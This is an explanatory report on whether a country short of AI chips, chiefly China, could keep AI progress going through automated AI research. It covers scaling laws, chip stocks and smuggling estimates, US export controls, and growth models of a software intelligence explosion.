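# Can a country with limited computing power keep AI progress going by automating AI research?

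## What the question means: compute, algorithms and automated research

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves when developers use more computing power, or compute, to train and run their models, and when they improve the software. Software here means everything except the chips: training methods, data, code, and techniques for improving a finished model's performance. A compute-limited country is one whose AI developers can get far less compute than the world's leading developers, so more of its progress has to come from software. The main real-world example is China, where US export controls limit access to advanced chips.

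Until recently, progress in software depended on a small supply of expert researchers. AI systems now do a growing part of their work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the US developer Anthropic: the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development with people supervising only in broad terms, up from 1% that March. If AI systems could do all of this work, a country short of chips might use the chips it has to run AI researchers. They would improve the software, which would in turn make them better researchers. The question is whether this cycle can keep AI advancing without many more chips.

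Writing code is only part of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides the work between scientists and engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Engineers implement the experiments, monitor them and fix what breaks. AI had so far helped most with the engineering, but Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. "Automated AI R&D" can therefore mean anything from a coding assistant to a laboratory without human researchers, and many of the larger claims about it concern only the most automated end of that range.

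### What a developer does with its chips

Training compute goes into the final training run, which produces a named model. Experiment compute goes into testing ideas before that run, often through smaller trial runs. Inference compute runs a finished model, either for customers or as an automated researcher. Developers also use compute to generate synthetic data for training later models. All of these uses draw on the same stock of chips, so a chip running an automated researcher can't at the same time run the experiments that researcher proposes, train its successor, or serve the customers whose payments buy more chips.

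Final training runs get most of the public attention but account for a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies using reported spending, stock-market filings and estimates of what each released model took to train. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies with research compute budgets of $216 million and $141 million. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Still, a chip shortage seems likely to hurt the search for ideas first, because most of the research money goes there.

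How much compute automated researchers use is unknown. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for public data on the inference compute that developers devote to research and found none. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to accompany a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that a leading company in the near future will spend 5–10% of its compute on running AI researchers, 35% on their experiments, and about 20% each on synthetic data, training and serving customers. These proportions are informed guesses, but if they are roughly right, experiments take several times as much compute as running the AI researchers.

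### What ten times the compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training runs grow, and they call such regularities scaling laws. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

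L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest loss a model of any size can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it on finite data. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6ND.

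A developer with a fixed compute budget must therefore trade model size against training data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, and that the large models of the day were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text and scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam-style questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. The gain required no extra training compute, but some of it may have come from a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, which Hoffmann and colleagues adopted because it improved results.

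Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the formula's published coefficients were wrong. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. The corrected coefficients are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio actually used to train Chinchilla.

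With these numbers, the predicted loss at Chinchilla's scale is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor and 0.16 can be improved. Ten times the compute allows a model a little over three times as large, trained on a little over three times as much text. This shrinks the improvable part by about a third, to 0.10, and lowers the total loss to 1.92. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.89. Halving the improvable part takes nearly fifty times the compute. Returns diminish steeply, but in the formula they never reach zero.

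The formula has two limitations today. First, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested its forecasts on training runs larger than those used for the fit, and the errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Second, the 20-to-1 ratio is best only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a given training budget. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio calls for, because a smaller model costs less to run. A country planning to run many copies of an AI researcher would have the same reason to do so.

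A larger gap lies between loss and ability, since the formula doesn't show at what loss a model can debug a program or design an experiment. OpenAI's chief scientist nonetheless regards progress on loss as the key to AI progress as a whole. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques merely make use of the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But Kaplan points out that this leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

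The second stage can make a model much more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although earlier whole-numbered generations of GPT had each taken around a hundred times more than the last. So a developer with a flat compute budget can improve its models in ways that the Chinchilla formula does not describe. These still require chips, since reinforcement learning has the model generate large numbers of attempts, which takes inference compute.

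### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The Chinchilla coefficients apply to one way of training a model. With a better method, developers can reach the same loss with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this improvement, and it doubles when the compute needed for a given level of ability halves. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple version of this measure. They report that algorithmic progress cut the compute needed to reach the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

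Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling either one produces the same gain. From outside a developer, it is hard to tell which of the two has increased. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs or better methods could have caused this acceleration.

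Suppose a country has a tenth of the leader's training compute and its efficiency triples every year. Its effective compute would reach three tenths of the leader's current level after one year, nine tenths after two, and the full level after about 2.1. The estimates of yearly efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collected range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because they measure different things. Reaching the leader's current level would take nearly six years at the lowest rate and one year at the highest.

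The sum assumes that an improvement multiplies efficiency by the same factor in small and huge training runs. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the size of the run. The sum also takes the yearly tripling as given, but finding better methods requires experiment compute, which the country is short of. Much of the disagreement about compute-limited countries is about how much a chip shortage slows the growth of efficiency.

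### Four meanings of "sustain"

People who ask whether a country could sustain AI progress may mean that progress never stops. Even very slow progress would meet this standard. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and each later one takes 40% longer than the one before, efficiency keeps rising, but the tenth doubling takes about 21 years. No technology can improve for ever, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that software has very roughly twelve factors of ten left to improve. In practice, it is more useful to take this meaning as improvement that continues for as long as anyone is planning for.

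Keeping AI progress going may instead mean maintaining its present rate. This is difficult because that rate has depended on fast-growing inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If a country's supply of chips and researchers stopped growing, automated research would have to make up for that lost growth just to keep progress at the same rate.

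Or they may mean that progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues call it a self-sustaining acceleration when AI progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers. If software alone drives the acceleration while compute stays fixed, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion. In the standard growth model, progress after full automation depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress slows if r is below 1, continues at a constant rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1.

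Finally, they may mean keeping pace with a better-equipped rival, which depends on the rival's growth rate as well as the country's own. Suppose again that the country has a tenth of the leader's compute, and that efficiency triples every year on both sides. This time the leader also triples its training compute every year, while the country's stays flat. The country keeps progressing at a steady threefold a year indefinitely. It reaches the leader's present level in 2.1 years, the level the leader will have next year in 4.1, and the level of the year after that in 6.1, so its lag grows by a year for every year the leader advances. A country whose own progress was slowing might still keep up if shortages of electricity or capital held the leader back.

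So a country can succeed in one sense and fail in another, and evidence that settles the question in one of the four senses may leave it open in the others. A country racing a rival could speed up its own AI progress and still be behind if the rival's acceleration had begun two years earlier. But a government that wants capable AI for its own hospitals and factories may not care about that gap.

### From Good's machine to the chip-limited country

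The idea of AI that improves AI predates the chips now in dispute. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument relies entirely on the machine's design ability and doesn't consider what it would need for its experiments or who would supply it. Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument in the 2000s and popularised the term "recursive self-improvement".

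In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a forecasting model centred on compute. In the model, AI abilities rise continuously with training compute and better algorithms, and AI gradually takes over economic tasks, including research. This replaced Good's single leap with a calculation whose inputs might run short. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* let readers change the assumptions and see how the forecast changed. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them.

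Later work has mostly been about those inputs. Cunningham and colleagues dispute Good's "unquestionably". They argue that even full automation need not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find or if people, compute or data become bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues, who include senior scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, think a software-driven explosion is possible and call the evidence on compute mixed. Experts at the 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

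Arguments about countries now involve the same uncertainty. Denain and Wu observe that a competitor who learns from the leaders which ideas work could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost, though the three companies they examine give only weak evidence that followers do this. Forethought, a research organisation, distinguishes the software loop from two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. It expects an explosion driven by software alone to come first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If progress needs all three loops, Forethought thinks countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, would play a larger part.

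## How much computing power a constrained country has

At the end of 2025 China had roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents of AI compute inside its borders, a little under a tenth of the world's stock. The H100 is a data-centre chip that the US company Nvidia released in 2022, and analysts use its speed at 8-bit arithmetic as a unit for counting other chips. The Chinese total is calculated from figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling. Indictments and press investigations indicate that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted towards China. Epoch AI puts this at a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself, so the legal and domestic stock was about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling, detected or not, is 660,000, which brings the total to roughly 1.9 million.

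US-headquartered cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an essay that uses Epoch AI's data. That is eight to nine times the Chinese stock. Estimates from late 2026 are both higher and lower. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a ratio of nine to one, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives roughly seven to one. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reportedly puts the ratio at about eight to one nationwide and ten to one between the five largest developers on each side.

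The compute ratio between individual developers matters more for a race but is less certain. Parrack thinks a leading US laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, presumably because the US total is spread across several large developers and a lot of ordinary cloud business. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a ratio of ten to one. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders can't easily tell which figure is more accurate.

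### Bought, made, smuggled and rented

Legal chip imports depend on both the US and Chinese governments. When Washington restricted Nvidia's best chips, the company designed a weaker one, the H20, to stay within the limits. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the US imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction that July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Beijing had still not approved imports of the stronger H200 after Washington opened the way to sales. Chinese officials had reportedly told developers to run their finished models on Chinese chips, while considering H200s for advanced research. Part of China's shortage therefore comes from Beijing's decision to build up a domestic industry.

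China's AI chip industry is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's best-known maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy, currently limits Huawei's output. The estimate already includes chips that use stockpiled foreign memory, smuggled memory or slower substitutes. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei would produce around 1% as much compute as Nvidia.

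The Hudson Institute cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, of the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips from Huawei in 2026 and 6.89 million from the United States. A B300 does somewhat more than twice the arithmetic of an H100, so Huawei's output would be very roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. That would add between a twelfth and a fifth to the stock China had at the start of the year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

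Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the amount in two ways. The first adds up reported cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and assumes that these make up about a quarter of all smuggling, which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The largest case involves $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips that US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting. The second multiplies the number of vendors in China's grey market by the volume each one sells, which gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

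The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of reports and the assumed detection rate relies on evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI's 90% range for the combined estimate is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

Chip smuggling seems to have continued on a large scale in 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An Anthropic and Amazon data centre listed by Epoch AI has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s on 1.1 gigawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts might power the equivalent of about 950,000. Much of the report's data is private, but some of its evidence comes from public trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as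 Taiwan records exporting to China. Taiwan logs the country it ships to, while China logs the country of manufacture, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, explain some of the gap, but the average price on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes was $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which points to AI servers.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and nobody has published a count of these. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The essay starts from all the computing power US cloud companies own and allows for what US developers rent, so the upper figure is best read as a ceiling. Moving even the lower figure from the American side to the Chinese side cuts the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from between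 eight and nine to about six.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, counts all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. It projects that the US will have six times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, or twelve times as much if it enforces its rules on rentals and smuggling and withdraws H200 licences. If the US total is about the same in both cases, roughly half of Chinese firms' projected 2027 compute comes through those three channels. On that projection, China's position depends heavily on US enforcement, at least until its own factories produce far more.

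### The export controls in force

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. For most of that time, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption in January with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Under the new policy, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume of that product shipped for use in the United States, and the orders may not take factory capacity away from US customers. The recipient must screen out unauthorised remote users. Because the cap is tied to US shipments, it will shrink as US buyers move to newer chips.

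Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally avoid these limits by renting the same chips, or better ones, in a third country. A BIS (2026) rule to stop this took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

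The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training cluster uses. BIS adds together data centres that share resources as one network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings.

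The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. It also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. A few days later the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers, to its trade blacklist, along with six other firms from the region. Companies had already begun to react. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

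Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre inside the United States and use it from abroad. The threshold also seems to allow rentals of a few hundred chips at a time from unconnected sites. These would be useless for a large training run but could support small experiments or a modest number of automated researchers.

### Keeping up with a growing stock

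China's share of world compute falls whenever its supply grows more slowly than everyone else's. Emberson reported in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A more recent figure from Epoch AI is lower, with the capacity added each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (doubling every nine months), after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

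Even at the slower rate, with the world's stock of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, China's 9% share would fall to 3.6% after one year and 1.4% after two if its own stock didn't grow. To hold its share, China would have had to add about 2.8 million H100-equivalents during 2026, at least seven times what Huawei seems likely to make.

Spending plans suggest the gap won't close soon. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. On average, each of the four American companies would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate. A Chinese company that buys smuggled or domestic chips also probably gets less compute for each dollar.

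### What the chips could do

China's 1.9 million H100-equivalents are a tenth of the world's largest stock, but they could in principle train nearly a dozen models on the scale of Grok 4 at once. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the US developer xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of that size needs around 160,000 H100s for three months.

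In practice, no single Chinese developer controls the whole stock, the chips come from different makers, and most are already used for other work. The training compute of frontier language models has also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that growth continued, China's stock at the end of 2025 could support two frontier runs at a time after one year, but after two years it could not complete even one in three months.

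OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax all use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. At OpenAI, according to Epoch AI, this work included experiments at different scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development. Based on the three companies' budgets and the shares that went to final runs, OpenAI spent about $480 million on final runs, 15 to 18 times as much as either Chinese company. It spent about $4.5 billion on other research compute, 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax.

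The comparison is loose, because OpenAI's figure is for 2024 and the Chinese ones come from stock-market filings of January 2026. It also covers two of China's smaller developers, and ByteDance or Alibaba might look different. But it suggests that a shortage of compute limits the search for better methods more than the size of the finished model. Epoch AI notes that both Chinese companies still need to do that search, even though they can learn from the leaders' published work.

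### How many automated researchers

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce by counting tokens. They reckon that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues treat that number as one researcher's working day:

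10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is an estimated 20 million, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that an AI system as good as a top human researcher would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. This is probably generous, because a more capable model may well be larger or reason for longer before it acts.

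A developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute could run 2 million researchers on the same assumptions, if it did nothing else with its chips. With only the 5–10% of compute that AI 2027 forecasts for this purpose, it could run 100,000 to 200,000. Once Chan and colleagues' margin of error is included, the range is 10,000 to 2 million. (This takes their token figure as the output of all OpenAI's chips. If it covers only the chips that OpenAI already sets aside for running models, more researchers would remain.)

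Leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. With automated AI research, even a developer a tenth of OpenAI's size would probably have a larger research workforce than any company has today.

Automated researchers would also need chips for their experiments. Suppose the developer has 200,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the stock in China, and gives 35% of them, or 70,000, to experiments, again following AI 2027. A thousand human researchers would have 70 chips each, but 100,000 automated ones would have less than one each. Most of them would spend their time reading, reasoning, writing code or waiting for chips. A leading company with ten times as many chips, divided in the same way, would have ten times as many researchers and so the same number of chips for each. But the smaller developer could run only a tenth as many experiments of a given size, and may be unable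 to run any near the scale of the leader's training runs. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute might make research only about 1.9 times as fast, because additional researchers and experiments bring diminishing returns.

The developer could also take compute from its customers, who get about 20% in AI 2027's split. Moving that share to research would either raise the automated workforce to between 500,000 and 600,000 or increase the compute for experiments by more than half. But the developer would lose the revenue that pays for chips, which a company could hardly afford for long without state support. The loss might be smaller in China than this split implies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that training is the largest use of compute in the country and that casual users, despite their numbers, use very little of it.

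Running automated researchers is inference, the job that Beijing wants Chinese chips to do. In principle, a developer could run its researchers on Huawei chips and save its Nvidia chips for experiments and training. But Huawei is short of fast memory, and inference suffers badly without enough of it, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory over and over to generate text.

A count in H100-equivalents may understate this disadvantage, because it measures only arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If newer hardware accounts for much of the difference, a country with older or weaker chips is further behind in automated researchers than in compute.

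### Countries with far less than China

Most countries have much less compute. Five US companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, China had around 9%, and xAI had about 3%. Everyone else, including the remaining US companies, shared about 17%. A country with 1% of the world's stock would have had some 220,000 H100-equivalents, enough to equip one developer like the one in the example above if it used every chip in the country. With 0.1%, it would have had 22,000, and a training run on the scale of Grok 4 would have occupied all of them for nearly two years. Such a country might still run 10,000 automated researchers, but they would share fewer than 8,000 chips for their experiments. For most of these countries the main obstacles are money and electricity, although Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries in the November rule now also need US licences. Pooling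 would help, since five countries with 1% each would together have a little over half as much compute as China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

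## The view that better software is enough

Even a developer with a tenth of OpenAI's compute could probably run more automated researchers than any AI company employs today. Some researchers think these automated researchers could keep improving AI without new chips, because more efficient software would let the same chips run more of them. Chan and colleagues point out that the effect strengthens as AI takes over more of the research, since each advance then speeds up a larger share of the work behind the next one.

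In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) model this idea. They assume that AI can do every part of AI research and that the stock of chips then stays fixed. They worry that AI might become dangerous very quickly with no new hardware for regulators to track, but the assumption of fixed chips also fits a country that can't buy more.

Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the number needed rises from 2 to 6 to 18. The workforce only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the first takes 2 months, the second 1.5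 and the third just over 1.1, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the number of papers each doubling needs.

### The growth model

Economists use a more general version of this example. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces it to Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

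dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the software, R is the amount of research effort, and dA/dt is how fast the software improves. The constant δ converts effort into progress.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers sometimes duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way, so that doubling their number less than doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce raises the pace by about half. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed workforce could improve the software by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 0.5, that percentage falls by about 30% each time the software doubles.

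With human researchers, R depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on the software itself. If C is the compute that runs the researchers and A measures how many of them a given amount of compute can run, the workforce is C × A. Putting this in place of R gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, better software raises the growth rate, because the larger workforce more than makes up for new ideas being harder to find. If λ is smaller, better software lowers the growth rate. In this model, the returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so the threshold of 1 is the point where λ equals β.

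Each doubling of the software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. With λ at 0.6, each doubling takes about 1.20 times as long as the last if r is 0.7, and about 0.93 times as long if r is 1.2. This difference compounds. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 1.2, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take seven and a half months, and the software level in the equation reaches infinity after fifteen months. If r is 0.7, ten doublings take just over two years and twenty take nearly fifteen years.

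Eth and Davidson's illustration leaves out duplicated work, which exaggerates the difference between high and low values of r, but it shows that progress could be fast before it slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, the software improves about thirtyfold in just under a year. They think this roughly matches a recent year of frontier progress from better software and more hardware combined.

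### A tenth of the chips

In the model, software never stops improving when r is below 1, but it grows as a power of time instead of exponentially (roughly the fourth power, with λ at 0.6 and r at 0.7), so the yearly percentage gain keeps shrinking. A country that only wants its AI to keep improving therefore doesn't need r to be above 1.

The amount of compute doesn't affect whether r is above 1 either. C appears in the growth rate as a multiplier, so it changes how fast a country moves along the curve but not the curve's shape. With λ at 0.6, a country with a tenth of the automated researchers makes progress at 0.1^0.6, or about a quarter, of the pace. The pace falls by less than the number of researchers because the missing researchers would partly have duplicated the others' work.

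If a country in this position has an r of 0.7 and its first doubling takes four months, compared with one month for the leader, its software would improve about sixfold in the first year, 3.4-fold in the second and 2.5-fold in the third. By the tenth year the gain would fall to about 40%, slightly below the lowest current estimate of yearly algorithmic progress. That is respectable progress for a decade without new chips, though most of it comes early.

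Keeping pace with the leader is much harder, and a high r makes it harder still, because the returns that would let a chip-limited country accelerate would also widen a better-equipped rival's lead. If r is 1.2 and both sides start with the same software on the same day, the leader's software improves a thousandfold in seven and a half months. The country's software improves less than fourfold in that time and takes two and a half years to improve a thousandfold.

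All of this counts only the chips that run automated researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the same growth law and warns that it doesn't cover shortages of training or experiment compute. Sceptics of the software view think a chip shortage harms progress most by limiting experiments.

### Eth and Davidson's evidence for r

Nobody can yet measure r in a fully automated laboratory, but researchers can estimate it from data on past human research. In the model, when research effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually does too, and the ratio of software's growth rate to that of research effort is λ/β.

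The best data that Eth and Davidson found come from image recognition, where Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data needed for reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson give these less weight because most have little to do with the deep learning behind today's AI.

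They also tried a much cruder comparison across algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while measures of the US programming workforce grew by around 7%, which would put r at about 4. They advise readers to be especially skeptical of this estimate.

The image-recognition figure needs several adjustments before it can be applied to automated AI research. It measures the efficiency of training, whereas the feedback loop depends on how much useful research a developer gets from running the trained models. It also leaves out improvements that developers make after training, and improvements that let models do things they couldn't do before. Eth and Davidson thought correcting for each omission might double r, so their best guess for r was 1 to 4.

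But compute grew throughout the period the data cover, and some of the progress may have come from the extra experiments this allowed. For the case where hardware is fixed, they lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion under those conditions at 30% to 60%.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, goes through similar adjustments one at a time:

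| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models further after training | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger scales of hardware, where easy gains remain | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

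The result depends heavily on the two upward steps. Without them, the reductions for fixed compute would lower r from 1.4 to about 0.6. Forethought supports the first step with small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, but the size of the second is mostly a guess. A separate calculation that counts only efficiency gains puts r between 1 and 2, but it omits the reductions for fixed compute. Forethought ends with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and a 60% chance that r will be above 1 when full automation arrives.

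### Simulations with no new chips

Forethought then simulated what would happen after full automation, with compute held constant from that point. It assumed that AI could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and that people would never pause the work to check safety or understand the results.

Forethought's version of the growth model splits research effort between the labour of AI researchers and the compute for their experiments, with each responsible for half of progress. Only the labour grows as software improves, so r becomes 0.5λ/β. The median values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, give the 1.2 in the table. Critics most dispute the assumption that extra labour can make up for scarce experiments fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1).

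Besides r, the simulations depend on how much faster software progress becomes when automation first arrives. Forethought cites another paper's survey of five AI researchers, whose answers imply a speed-up of about 10 times when they estimated the total directly and 28 times when they estimated each source of speed-up separately. The growth model implies about 15 times. Forethought chose a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

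In 57% of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it made at least ten. A year of progress here means as much as frontier AI recently made in a year from compute and software combined. For comparison, the first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2. Since Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, making three years of overall progress in one year takes six years' worth of software progress.

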